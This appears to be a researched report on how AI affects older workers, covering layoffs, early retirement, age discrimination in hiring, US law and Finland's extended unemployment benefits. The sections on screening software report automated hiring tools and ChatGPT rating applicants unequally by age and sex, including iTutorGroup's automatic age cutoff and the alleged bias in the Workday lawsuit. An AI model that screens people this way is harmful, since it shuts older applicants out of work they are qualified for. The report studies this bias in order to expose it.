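The "35 and over" group is much broader than people near retirement, and most of its members are probably in mid-career. The federal survey shows that displaced workers over 55 are the least likely to find new work, whatever the cause of their job loss, so the delay may well be longer for them, but Goldman's figures can't confirm it. If Mei compared both age groups with displaced workers of all ages, some of the two-week difference is the usual effect of age on a job search.

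The figures come from the government's displaced worker survey, which doesn't ask about AI. A programmer whose employer went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI would count as displaced from an exposed job. Mei used answers from more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, or roughly 1,500 a year. Only some of the 2025 group held exposed jobs, and dividing them by age makes the groups even smaller. The latest interviews took place in January 2026, when only people who had lost their jobs around the start of 2025 could have been out of work for a full year. The 10-point estimate must therefore rest on very few people or on a projection.

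Mei described the effects as similar in size to those of earlier technologies. That comparison draws on research with Jessica Rindels that followed more than 20,000 Americans born in the 1950s and 1960s or in the 1980s. The two economists identified the occupations that had lost the most jobs to technology in each decade since 1980. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that people displaced from these occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their pay on return had fallen by over 3 percent more. Many had moved down to more routine jobs. Over ten years, the group's real earnings grew about 5 percentage points less than those of other displaced workers and nearly 10 points less than those of people who had never been displaced.

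Recessions added about three weeks to the gap in time spent unemployed and 5 percentage points to the gap in the risk of leaving the labor force. Younger people, graduates and city dwellers lost about half as much over the decade as other people displaced by technology. People who had spent less time in the lost job also did better, probably because more of their knowledge was useful elsewhere.

This suggests that a long-serving 58-year-old would do badly, but the research contains little direct evidence on anyone that old. A person born in 1960 turned 58 in 2018, so ten years of earnings after that age aren't available yet, and people born in the 1980s were still under 50. The ten-year losses must therefore come mainly from people displaced in early or mid-career.

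### How many layoffs employers blame on AI

The best-known count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find work. It adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January through November 2026, or 21 percent of the total. That was 160 percent more than a year earlier. The firm has counted 214,218 such cuts since 2023, when it began tracking AI separately.

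AI's share grew partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 692,510 announced cuts of all kinds over the same eleven months, down 41 percent from 2025. The monthly figures also vary widely, from about 1,300 cuts that employers blamed on AI in October to 20,992 in November. By then, insurers and consumer goods makers had joined technology companies in citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Office staff at insurers include many of the clerical workers whom Manning and Aguirre considered least able to cope with a layoff.

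These are announced cuts, and employers may make some of them without layoffs. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, which leaves time for some people to retire on schedule. Employers also supply the reasons for the cuts, and they may prefer to tell investors that AI, rather than weak sales, is the cause. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) contrasts employers' explanations with labor market data that don't clearly support them. Employers could also understate AI's role by replacing workers with AI and calling the layoffs a reorganization.

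Even taken at face value, the cuts blamed on AI in 2026 are small compared with overall US job displacement. The federal survey counted 7.4 million displaced workers from 2023 through 2025, or about 2.5 million a year, and the AI cuts come to about 6 percent of that annual rate. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's tally of 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI and 319,000 new construction jobs building data centers, but those jobs are of little use to a 60-year-old insurance clerk.

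The published totals don't give the ages of the people affected, so they can't show whether older workers are losing more than their share of jobs. In November, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman expected the "low-hire, low-fire" job market, which favors people who already have jobs, to last another year.

### Retiring to avoid AI

Some older workers say they chose to leave their jobs because of AI. The Dangerous Economist's *The Workers Opting to Retire Instead of Taking On AI* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article about people who didn't want to spend their last working years adapting to AI. In an AARP survey that Sanzenbacher cites, 28 percent of workers aged 55 and over saw AI only as a threat, and 18 percent saw it only as an opportunity.

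Jennifer Kerns retired in March 2026, aged 60, after more than 30 years in the technology industry. *More tech workers are retiring early* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that AI had become the "sole focus" of GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where she was a program manager. Kerns felt able to learn the tools and wasn't afraid of losing her job, but she disliked AI and thought it was a bubble. She had been planning to retire anyway. Nearly all the managers above her had left within a couple of years, and her youngest child would soon be too old for the family's health insurance.

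Without AI, Kerns might have retired the same month or stayed until 62. Interviews like hers show that AI can be a reason to leave, but not how often it is the deciding one. Journalists writing about AI-driven retirements look for people who retired because of AI, and a 60-year-old who learned the tools and stayed is less newsworthy. Early retirement was also common before AI. Rogelberg cites an Allianz Life study in which 42 percent of Americans had retired earlier than they intended, many for reasons they couldn't control.

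AARP quotes Sanzenbacher as saying that people leave because "they don't want to learn this whole new thing". That may be true of some, but the study's estimate for retirement was only 0.02 points. People who left at 60 to avoid AI and had no plans to work again would probably have told the interviewer they were retired, so the estimate should have been larger if there were many of them in exposed jobs. A wave of retirements limited to technology companies might still not show up in the estimate, because those companies employ few of the country's older workers.

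### Voluntary buyouts

In April 2026, a month after Kerns left, Microsoft made its first voluntary buyout offer. In a voluntary buyout, a company pays employees to resign or retire by a certain date, which lets it cut staff without choosing whom to dismiss. Long-serving employees are often the most interested, since they may already have enough savings to stop working.

Whether accepting is really voluntary depends on what people expect to happen if they refuse. Suppose a 62-year-old wants to work for three more years, and each year is worth $50,000 to her after allowing for the free time she gives up. Her employer offers $100,000 if she leaves now. If she refuses and the firm soon lays her off, she will get $25,000 in severance pay and probably won't find another job. With *p* as the chance of a layoff, staying is worth:

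Value of staying = (1 − *p*) × $150,000 + *p* × $25,000

If her job is safe, she should turn the offer down, because staying is worth $150,000. If she thinks the chance of a layoff is above 40 percent, staying is worth less than $100,000 and she should take the money. Her employer would record a voluntary departure, and she might tell an interviewer that she had retired, although she would have kept working if she had felt secure. Rumors about AI could change her decision even if the company had no plans to replace her.

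CFi.CN's *AI变革太猛科技老兵不愿适应 提前退休潮席卷行业* (2026) describes buyouts such as Microsoft's as a way to replace expensive senior staff with cheaper entry-level employees. That fits poorly with the payroll evidence, which shows that firms have hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. A company cutting staff costs may instead leave the jobs empty. The article also reports that some experts worry companies will lose senior engineers' judgment just when they need it to set sensible rules for using AI.

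### Falling participation among people over 55

The *Journal* article also reported that the share of Americans over 55 who are in the labor force has fallen to 37.2 percent, the lowest in more than 20 years, from around 40 percent in the 2010s. It attributed part of the decline to rising home values and stock prices. But this group has no upper age limit, and its average age has risen as the large baby boom generation has aged.

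Suppose 65 percent of people aged 55 to 64 are in the labor force, along with 20 percent of people aged 65 and over, and neither rate ever changes. If people aged 55 to 64 make up 48 percent of the whole group, its participation rate is:

0.48 × 65 + 0.52 × 20 = 41.6 percent

If their share then drops to 40 percent because more people have passed 65, the rate falls to 38.0 percent, even if no one retires earlier than before. Aging alone can produce a decline about as large as the actual one. To tell whether people are leaving sooner, researchers have to compare people of the same age in different years, such as 62-year-olds in 2019 and 2026.

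### Work after the main career

Many people who leave a long-held job do freelance, consulting or part-time work for a few years before they stop working. Researchers call this bridge employment. It can help people afford to leave a career early, which may be harder if AI is reducing the supply of such work.

*Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi, 2026) is based on interviews with 21 professionals in India between January and March 2025. Fourteen were already doing such work and seven were moving into it. The study defined older workers as anyone over 40, but its participants were between 47 and 71, with an average age of 57.

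Some of them had already lost income or work. One freelance writer used to earn 4 or 5 cents a word and now competed with younger people who would accept 1 cent. A client had told him that AI produced the text for free and that quality didn't matter. A content strategist's monthly workload fell from 1,000 pieces to 650 after his employer brought in an AI tool, and he suspected that managers were giving the rest to the tool. An architect who was moving into teaching didn't know which skills her students would need and had nobody to tell her.

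Others found that AI made a new career easier. An illustrator took a job preparing storyboards for AI-assisted films, where he could sketch a scene by hand and have the software render it. A product manager was thinking of starting a company and planned to use AI agents for customer support, so she could spend her time raising money instead of hiring. Several people saw their judgment as an advantage over younger colleagues who were quicker with the tools.

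The study can't show how common either experience is. Nayak and colleagues recruited through sites such as LinkedIn and Upwork and chose people who had been exposed to generative AI for at least two years, so anyone who had retired to avoid it was unlikely to take part. Most participants were also well paid by Indian standards. In a national survey they cite, only 29 percent of elderly Indians had access to a pension or social security scheme, and many people who want to stop working can't afford to. An American with Social Security and a company pension can more easily turn down work at 1 cent a word and retire for good.

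### Why headcounts have barely changed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found steady employment among experienced workers in exposed jobs, which seems hard to square with more of them leaving. But the number of older workers in an occupation also depends on how many people join it:

Workers at the end of the year = workers at the start − departures + new hires + people who reached the age limit

The number of older workers in an occupation can stay the same even when more of them leave. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers aged 50 and over. Each year 90 leave, 50 colleagues turn 50, and employers hire 40 people aged 50 and over from elsewhere. If departures rise to 110 and employers hire 20 more people in their fifties, the total is still 1,000, although 20 more people have lost or given up their jobs. The payroll study's oldest group starts at 50 and Sanzenbacher's at 55, so in the payroll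 study, growth among people aged 50 to 54 could hide a decline among people in their sixties.

The two findings would be compatible even if employers had replaced none of the extra people who left. In Sanzenbacher's data, the most exposed fifth of workers have scores above 70 and the least exposed fifth have scores below 30. A 40-point gap is about 2.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to an annual exit rate about 1.1 percentage points higher. Between November 2022 and June 2026, that difference would have reduced the number of older workers in the most exposed jobs by about 4 percent compared with the least exposed. The payroll estimate for workers over 50 is too imprecise to rule out a decline of that size. This is only a rough check because the two studies score exposure differently.

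Dominski and colleagues' quarterly analysis also found higher unemployment among people aged 50 to 64 from exposed occupations. This supports Sanzenbacher's result less than a finding from a separate survey would, because both studies use the Current Population Survey and partly cover the same people. Goldman's figures come from a supplement to the same survey, so a problem with its recent samples could make all three results wrong.

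Payroll records that follow individuals could resolve much of this uncertainty by showing how many people left exposed jobs at each age from 55 to 70, whether employers replaced them, and how old the replacements were. Linking those records to unemployment claims and Social Security payments would help distinguish people who wanted another job from those who had retired. The Health and Retirement Study, which asks about retirement plans years in advance, could show whether people in exposed jobs are retiring earlier than they had planned. The next displaced worker survey, due in January 2028, would be much more useful if it asked whether AI had taken over the person's work.

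## Age discrimination in hiring, by people and by software

Displaced Americans in their late fifties and sixties are less likely than younger ones to be back at work, but employers' preference for younger applicants is only one possible reason. To isolate the effect of age on hiring, economists send employers applications from fictitious applicants.

### How a résumé experiment isolates age

In a résumé experiment, researchers write matched applications, assign each an age at random, send them to real job openings and count how many employers call back. Résumés rarely include a birth date, so the usual signal of age is the year the applicant finished high school. Because the ages are random, a clear gap in callbacks across thousands of applications has to come from how employers react to age or to something they infer from it.

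Work history is the hardest part of a résumé to match between older and younger applicants. A 30-year-old secretary may have eight years of experience, while a 65-year-old may have more than forty. If researchers give both of them eight years, the older résumé looks odd, and an employer may reject it for that reason alone. If they give the older applicant forty years, the two no longer have the same experience. Neumark, Burn and Button (2019), in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, used both kinds of older résumé, and added some showing a move to a less demanding job late in the applicant's career.

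Researchers sent more than 40,000 applications for over 13,000 openings in 12 US cities. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. The table shows callback rates for the youngest and oldest groups in the jobs where the gap was widest.

| Job and sex of applicant | Aged 29–31 | Aged 64–66 | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant, women | 14.4% | 7.6% | 47% |
| Retail sales, women | 28.7% | 18.4% | 36% |
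| Retail sales, men | 20.9% | 14.7% | 30% |

Women of about 50 who applied for administrative jobs received callbacks 10.3 percent of the time, so more than half of the drop in callbacks came by that age. The gaps between age groups were smaller for men who applied to be security guards or janitors.

### Correcting for how much applicants vary

Even a callback gap from a well-run experiment can mislead if employers think older applicants vary more in ways a résumé doesn't show. Two 30-year-old sales clerks with the same résumé are probably fairly alike. Two 65-year-olds have had 35 more years in which one kept learning and the other didn't. If employers call anyone whose likely quality clears some bar, then:

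Chance of a callback = chance that (quality shown on the résumé + hidden quality − any penalty for age) exceeds the bar

Suppose an employer's bar is 100, the résumés show a quality of 90, and the employer does not penalize age. If hidden quality has a standard deviation of 10 points among younger applicants and 15 among older ones, about 16 percent of the younger applicants and 25 percent of the older ones clear the bar. The employer would therefore call more of the older applicants, and the same effect could hide real discrimination. If the résumés show a quality of 110 instead, 84 percent of the younger applicants and 75 percent of the older ones clear the bar.

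To correct for age differences in how much applicants vary in qualities their résumés don't show, Neumark, Burn and Button added skills such as fluent Spanish to some résumés at random. An extra skill changes an employer's decision less often when these hidden qualities vary a lot, so comparing the skill's effect across age groups shows how much that variation differs between them. The method works only if employers value at least some of the added skills equally in younger and older applicants.

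After the corrections, the evidence of discrimination remained strong for older women but became considerably weaker for older men. The three economists suggest that employers may judge women's looks more harshly as women age, and that the law may protect older women less well because it treats age and sex discrimination as separate offenses.

### Results from Europe and from job ads

Carlsson and Eriksson (2019), in *Age discrimination in hiring decisions*, sent Swedish employers over 6,000 applications from fictitious people aged 35 to 70. Callbacks began falling for applicants in their early forties and were very low for those near retirement age, and the decline was steeper for women. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2023), in *The state of hiring discrimination*, pooled résumé experiments from many countries and found that older applicants face about as much discrimination as members of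 ethnic minorities.

Callback rates don't cover people who never apply. For *Help Really Wanted* (2022), Burn, Firoozi and colleagues reversed the usual design by posting fictitious ads for administrative assistants, retail staff and security guards and studying who replied. They took wording from real ads and randomly varied whether it invoked stereotypes about older people, such as their supposed difficulty with technology. The stereotyped ads attracted noticeably younger applicants, even when the wording never mentioned age. They estimated that such language could reduce the hiring of older people about as much as discrimination against those who do apply.

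Every résumé experiment also measures only callbacks. An employer who calls a 65-year-old may still hire someone younger after meeting both. The jobs in these studies are also mostly ones that people can get without a long interview process. AI can do much more of an accountant's or software engineer's work than of the jobs studied, and a 60-year-old applying for work in those fields may have a quite different experience.

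### Dislike and guesswork

Employers may turn down older applicants because they, their staff or their customers would rather not work with older people, which economists call taste-based discrimination. They may also use age to guess at what they can't see, which is called statistical discrimination. For example, they may assume that a 60-year-old is slow with new software, expects a high salary, will cost more in health insurance or will soon retire. Better information about the applicant can reduce statistical discrimination but does little about the taste-based kind.

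Employers surveyed for the Swedish study worried mainly that people past 40 were less able to learn new tasks, less flexible and less ambitious. Some employers may also give such reasons because they sound more respectable than admitting a dislike of older workers, so researchers look for evidence in what employers do. *Older Workers Need Not Apply*, by Burn, Button and colleagues, compared the text of the ads in the 40,000-application experiment with the callbacks from the same employers. Employers whose ads used phrases close to stereotypes about older people's health, personality or skills were more likely to discriminate against older men. Only the phrases about personality predicted discrimination against older women.

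This fits the guesswork explanation, since an employer who needs someone to lift heavy boxes may assume that a 65-year-old can't. But an employer who dislikes older people may also choose wording that discourages them from applying, and researchers can't determine the motive from the text of an ad.

The worry that older applicants will soon retire is a fairly weak reason not to hire them for most of these jobs. A 58-year-old who plans to work until 67 could stay longer than many younger recruits do. The worry makes more sense for jobs that need long training, or when the applicant is already 65.

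### AI skills on an older applicant's résumé

If employers reject older applicants because they assume these applicants can't use new technology, proof that they can should help. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, tested this in August and September 2025 with 1,725 people who had hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States. Each participant saw 10 to 15 pairs of fictitious résumés and chose one applicant from each pair to interview. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer.

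In some pairs, one candidate was about 60 and the other about 32. The younger candidate had no AI skills. The older candidate either didn't mention AI, described AI skills without proof, or described them and held a certificate from LinkedIn, a technology company or a university. When neither candidate had AI skills, recruiters would have picked each about half the time if age made no difference. They picked the older candidate about 30 percent of the time for graphic design, 35 percent for office work and 38 percent for software engineering.

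AI skills raised these rates for almost every job and type of proof. Stephany and colleagues used a logistic regression, in which each skill multiplies the odds of an invitation:

New odds = old odds × e^β

A company AI certificate raised an older office assistant's chance from 35 percent to about 54 percent (β = 0.76, which multiplies the odds by 2.14). For designers, the same certificate raised it from 30 to only about 41 percent, perhaps because many recruiters distrust AI in creative work. The paper gives two different ranges for older software engineers with certificates, 44 to 50 percent and 50 to 55 percent, so AI skills may have removed about half of the age penalty or all of it.

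AI skills added roughly 5 to 10 points for office assistants with no disadvantage in age or education, while the better certificates added 15 points or more for older ones. The extra gain suggests that some recruiters had assumed a 60-year-old office worker couldn't use AI tools. Software engineers show no such consistent difference.

In the experiment, a 60-year-old with AI skills did about as well when applying for some jobs as a 32-year-old without them. If both listed the skills, the older candidate would probably fall behind again, and more applicants of every age will list them as AI use spreads. For now, the skills may give older applicants an advantage, since few older workers use AI. Generation, an employment nonprofit, found in a survey of five countries that only 15 percent of employees over 45 in entry-level and mid-level jobs used generative AI at work.

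The researchers also gave older candidates about as much relevant experience as younger ones, three to five years for office assistants. A 60-year-old with such a short record may have looked strange, a problem Neumark, Burn and Button tried to avoid. The recruiters were answering an online survey with nothing at stake. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, funded the work through its AI Economy Institute.

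Recruiters who often used AI themselves rewarded AI skills more, so a certificate that helps an applicant at one firm may do little at another. In Generation's survey, 90 percent of US hiring managers said they were likely to consider someone under 35 for a job involving AI, and only 32 percent said so for someone over 60. Yet in Generation's earlier surveys, 89 percent of employers said midcareer and older workers performed at least as well as younger ones.

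### How age gets into screening software

Large employers receive far more applications than their staff can read, so many use software to score, rank or filter them. An application can reveal age even without a birth date. A graduation year gives it almost exactly, and the length of a work history comes close. Old job titles, discontinued software and even an email provider can also hint at it. If a company trains a model on its past hires, and most of them were under 40, the model can learn to favor résumés that look like theirs without receiving anyone's age.

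A small difference in scores can matter a great deal when software picks only the top candidates. Suppose a tool shortlists the top 10 percent of younger applicants, and older applicants score 0.3 standard deviations lower on average, with the same spread. At the same cutoff, only 5.7 percent of older applicants would make the shortlist, so their chances would be 43 percent lower. Many employers also buy the same software. An applicant rejected by a prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but applying more widely won't help a 60-year-old much if the same model gives them a low score at fifty companies.

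Language models don't always favor the young, though. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025), ChatGPT wrote and rated tens of thousands of résumés. It made women younger and less experienced than men, and gave its highest ratings to older men. As in the résumé experiments, older women fared worse than older men. But ratings of invented résumés may not carry over to a commercial product that compares real applicants with a particular job, and AI companies have since replaced the models tested.

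The clearest American case of age bias in hiring software involved a simple age cutoff. iTutorGroup hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over, turning away more than 200 qualified Americans. One applicant discovered the cutoff by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only with the more recent date. The company denied wrongdoing but paid $365,000 to settle the case in 2023.

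Software is easy to test for age bias because it can score the same résumé repeatedly with different graduation years. Nobody can test a human manager this way. But outsiders can rarely test a commercial system this thoroughly, and a bias that comes from many small clues is harder to find than a fixed age limit.

### What federal law forbids

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over from discrimination in hiring, dismissal, pay and promotion at employers with at least 20 employees. An employer breaks the law if it rejects a 60-year-old because it assumes people of that age learn slowly, even if it doesn't dislike older people.

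Age discrimination in hiring is hard to prove. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), a worker who claims intentional age discrimination has to show that the employer would have decided differently if not for age. An employee dismissed after 20 years has performance reviews, emails and colleagues who may testify, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't know who got the job, how old that person was or what the manager said. Workers who win can recover lost pay under federal law, doubled if the violation was willful, but nothing for emotional distress, so few lawyers will take on a case over a modestly paid clerical job.

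The other route is a disparate impact claim, in which a worker argues that a rule or practice harms older people disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court allowed such age claims in 2005, but an employer can defeat them by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Courts disagree about whether job applicants can bring these claims, because the relevant clause of the Act refers to how an employer treats its "employees".

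Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, applied for a job that required at least three but no more than seven years of experience. The company hired a 29-year-old. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that Kleber couldn't bring a disparate impact claim because he was an applicant rather than an employee. A court in Atlanta had reached the same conclusion about applicants three years earlier. A screening program could apply the same kind of experience limit to thousands of people in seconds.

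### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of how this law applies to AI is a lawsuit against Workday. More than 11,500 organizations use the company's hiring software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued in 2023 after being turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

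Mobley argues that Workday, though not the employer in any of these cases, is liable as the employers' agent because they handed part of their hiring to its software (Law and the Workplace, 2025). In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California let the case go ahead on that theory. If the theory holds up, applicants could sue one software company over a practice common to hundreds of employers, and software companies would have a strong reason to test their products for bias.

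In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action, which lets people with similar age claims choose to join the case. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), Mobley proposed including everyone aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". More than 15,000 people have joined.

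Workday then argued that the Act doesn't protect applicants from practices with unequal effects, citing the two appeals courts. Lin, whose court doesn't have to follow them, rejected the argument on March 6, 2026. HR Dive (2026) reports that she found persuasive the EEOC's longstanding view that the Act does protect applicants from such practices. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June she also kept the claims under California's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the March ruling before the case was over, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

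On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and not to allow wider class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. Three features are at issue. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that each employer chooses whether to switch the features on, that recruiters make the decisions, and that there is no evidence the features ever scored most of the 15,000. A hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, people in the collective would have to sue on their own, which few could afford.

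Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That is weaker evidence than it may seem, since people joined the case because employers had rejected them. They would report much the same results from both groups even if the software did rate older people lower.

A more serious problem for the plaintiffs is that the data they obtained from Workday don't include anyone's age, so their expert did not analyze age. A court can't tell whether the software disadvantages older applicants until someone compares how often it recommends older and younger ones. Workday has tested its products for bias, but Lin ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the results. Workday told HR Dive that it doesn't train its tools to use or identify age, but a model can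 still disadvantage older people through their graduation years and work histories. After more than three years, the court has not decided whether the software treats older applicants worse.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The order doesn't change the Act, and people can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, but now without the EEOC's investigators and lawyers. Losing that help matters most in cases about software, where evidence is expensive to get and companies hold nearly all of it.

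The EEOC was never very active in this area. It had filed a brief supporting Mobley, but according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), even before the order it had not brought its own case over an employer's use of AI. The iTutorGroup case is an exception only if a fixed age limit counts as AI. The agency filed only about 97 lawsuits over all kinds of discrimination in the year to September 2026, by Littler's (2026) preliminary count.

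The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring practices that discriminate unintentionally, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the Uniform Guidelines of 1978. If so, withdrawing them would have little direct effect on older workers, because they never applied to age. A change in the agency's view that the Act protects applicants would matter more, since Lin relied partly on that view.

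### Signing away an age claim

Companies that cut staff often offer severance pay in return for a promise not to sue. A 1990 amendment to the Act, the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, sets rules for such promises when the employee is 40 or over. The agreement has to be understandable, mention the age discrimination law by name, and offer something the employee wasn't already owed. It can't cover future violations. The employer must advise the employee in writing to consult a lawyer, and give them at least 21 days to decide and 7 days after signing to change their mind.

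In group layoffs and buyouts, employees have 45 days to decide, and the employer must also list the job titles and ages of everyone in the unit, both those it selected and those it did not. If a company selected 9 of the 15 people aged 55 and over in a department but only 6 of the 45 younger ones, the older employees were more than four times as likely to lose their jobs. That gap may have an innocent explanation, but a lawyer can see from the list that the case is worth a closer look.

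The Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that an employee can sue for age discrimination and keep the severance pay if the agreement breaks these rules. The rules give a 60-year-old considering a buyout some time and information, but not the likelihood that she will lose her job if she refuses. Job applicants get nothing comparable. An employer doesn't have to tell them the ages of the people it interviewed.

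### Whether stronger laws help older workers

Most age discrimination cases that reach a lawyer are about dismissal, so a law meant to help older workers get hired may make employers less willing to hire them. Suppose an employer thinks an older recruit has a 2 percent chance of suing over a later dismissal, and that a suit would cost $150,000. The expected legal cost of hiring that person is $3,000. If a rejected applicant has a 0.1 percent chance of suing, the expected cost of rejecting the person is $150. Taxes on dismissing older workers, which some European countries have tried, may discourage hiring for the same reason.

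Lahey (2008), in *State Age Protection Laws and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act*, found some evidence that age discrimination laws can reduce older workers' employment. After federal enforcement became stronger in the late 1970s, white men over 50 in states with their own age discrimination laws, where it was easier to bring a claim, worked 1 to 1.5 fewer weeks a year than those in other states. They were also slightly less likely to be hired and slightly more likely to be retired.

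Later research is more favorable to the laws. Some states allow larger damages than federal law does, or cover smaller firms. Neumark, Burn and colleagues (2019), in *Do State Laws Protecting Older Workers from Discrimination Reduce Age Discrimination*, sent résumés for retail sales jobs in every state and compared the callback gap with the strength of each state's laws. Their preferred estimates showed less discrimination against older men and women in states that allowed larger damages for age discrimination. Their clearest finding was that stronger laws did not reduce callbacks for older applicants. However, the study randomized applicants' ages but not state laws, and states with strong laws may differ in other ways, such as employers' attitudes. Retail jobs also have high turnover, so retailers may worry less about future dismissals than a bank or an insurer would.

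Neumark and Song (2013), in *Do Stronger Age Discrimination Laws Make Social Security Reforms More Effective?*, studied the effects of raising the full retirement age. Among the people affected, employment rose more and benefit claiming fell more in states with stronger age discrimination laws. This suggests that the laws help people who want to keep working.

The laws did much less during the Great Recession. In *Did Age Discrimination Protections Help Older Workers Weather the Great Recession?*, Neumark and Button (2014) compared older with younger workers, in states with stronger and weaker laws, before, during and after the downturn. They found very little evidence that stronger laws protected older workers, and some estimates suggested that older workers did worse where the laws were stronger. When firms are cutting jobs everywhere, discrimination is hard to distinguish from ordinary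 layoffs. Employers unsure of future sales may also be especially wary of hiring people who could be costly to dismiss.

Employers are in a similar position, even without a recession, when they aren't sure how many people they will need once AI improves. Stronger laws are therefore likely to help a 60-year-old less when AI or a recession has made firms reluctant to hire.

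## Extended unemployment benefits as a route to retirement in Finland and Austria

A 58-year-old whom nobody will hire still needs an income. Many European countries let older people draw unemployment benefits for longer than younger ones. If the benefits last until a pension begins, as they can in Norway, a layoff becomes retirement in practice. The youngest age at which this works is:

Youngest age at layoff = age at which a pension begins − years of unemployment benefits

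A worker whose pension starts at 60 has to keep a job until 59 if unemployment benefits last one year, but only until 56 if they last four, to avoid a gap before the pension starts. Employers can work this out too, so longer benefits may affect who loses a job as well as how long people stay out of work.

### One worker's path through the Finnish system

About 90 percent of Finnish workers belong to an unemployment fund, which pays members who lose their jobs a benefit based on their earlier wages. In the late 2010s the benefit usually lasted up to 400 weekdays, or 500 weekdays (100 weeks) for people aged 58 and over with enough work history. Anyone who had reached a qualifying age before those days ran out, and had worked for at least five of the previous 20 years, could keep drawing the benefit until 65, a route economists call the unemployment tunnel.

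Suppose a bookkeeper born in March 1958 loses her job in May 2017. Her qualifying age is 61.

| Year | Age | What she can live on |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 59 | Regular unemployment benefit, from May |
| 2018 | 60 | The same benefit. Looser rules for disability pensions now apply to her too |
| 2019 | 61 | Her 500 days run out in April, a month after her birthday, and the extension begins |
| 2020–2021 | 62–63 | Extended benefit |
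| 2022 | 64 | An old-age pension with no reduction for claiming early |
| 2023 | 65 | The extended benefit ends, if she has not already taken her pension |

A special rule lets people on extended benefits who were born before 1962 take an unreduced pension at 64, according to *Old-age pension for long-term unemployed* from Kela, Finland's social insurance agency. The bookkeeper has to register as a job seeker, but officials apply the search requirements leniently at her age.

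If she had lost the job in November 2016, her benefit would have run out in October 2018, five months before she turned 61. She would then have had to apply for a smaller, means-tested payment. An employer who wanted to part with her on good terms therefore had a reason to wait until she was 59.

Finnish governments have repeatedly raised the qualifying age. The table draws on Kyyrä and Pesola (2017), *Long-Term Effects of Extended Unemployment Benefits for Older Workers*, for the history and Kela's *Basic unemployment allowance* for the current rules.

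| Year of birth | Qualifying age when regular benefits run out | Approximate youngest age at job loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 57 | 55 |
| 1950–1954 | 59 | 57 |
| 1955–1956 | 60 | 58 |
| 1957–1960 | 61 | 59 |
| 1961–1962 | 62 | 60 |
| 1963 | 63 | 61 |
| 1964 | 64 | 62 |
| 1965 or later | No extension | None |

Finns who turned 61 in 2026 are the first who can't use extended unemployment benefits as a route to retirement at all. When their regular benefits run out, they can apply for a means-tested general benefit, which replaced Kela's older unemployment payments on May 1, 2026, according to the Finnish Centre for Pensions' *Considering a partial old-age pension?* (2026). It is too early to measure how the phase-out has affected their employment.

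### Two more years before the tunnel opened

A 2005 reform in Finland raised the minimum age at job loss for extended benefits from 55 to 57, but only for people born in 1950 or later. Kyyrä and Pesola used this birth-date cut-off in a regression discontinuity study of 67,352 people who had worked in the private sector in 2001. Between 2004 and 2013, those born just after the cut-off worked about seven months (9 percent) more and spent about eight months less unemployed than those born just before it.

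About 49 percent of people in each birth year were unemployed at some point in that decade, so the reform seems to have delayed layoffs more than it prevented them. Among those who became unemployed, people born in 1949 spent an average of 39 months without work, compared with 27 months for people born in 1950.

The reform didn't push more people onto disability or sickness benefits, which suggests that most people who worked longer were fit to do so. Over the ten years, the government gained about €15,000 per person from extra taxes and lower benefit payments. Some smaller changes took effect at the same birth-date cutoff. The 1950 group's benefits were slightly lower on average, which would have made the tunnel less attractive, but large employers also paid a little less toward them, which would have made layoffs cheaper.

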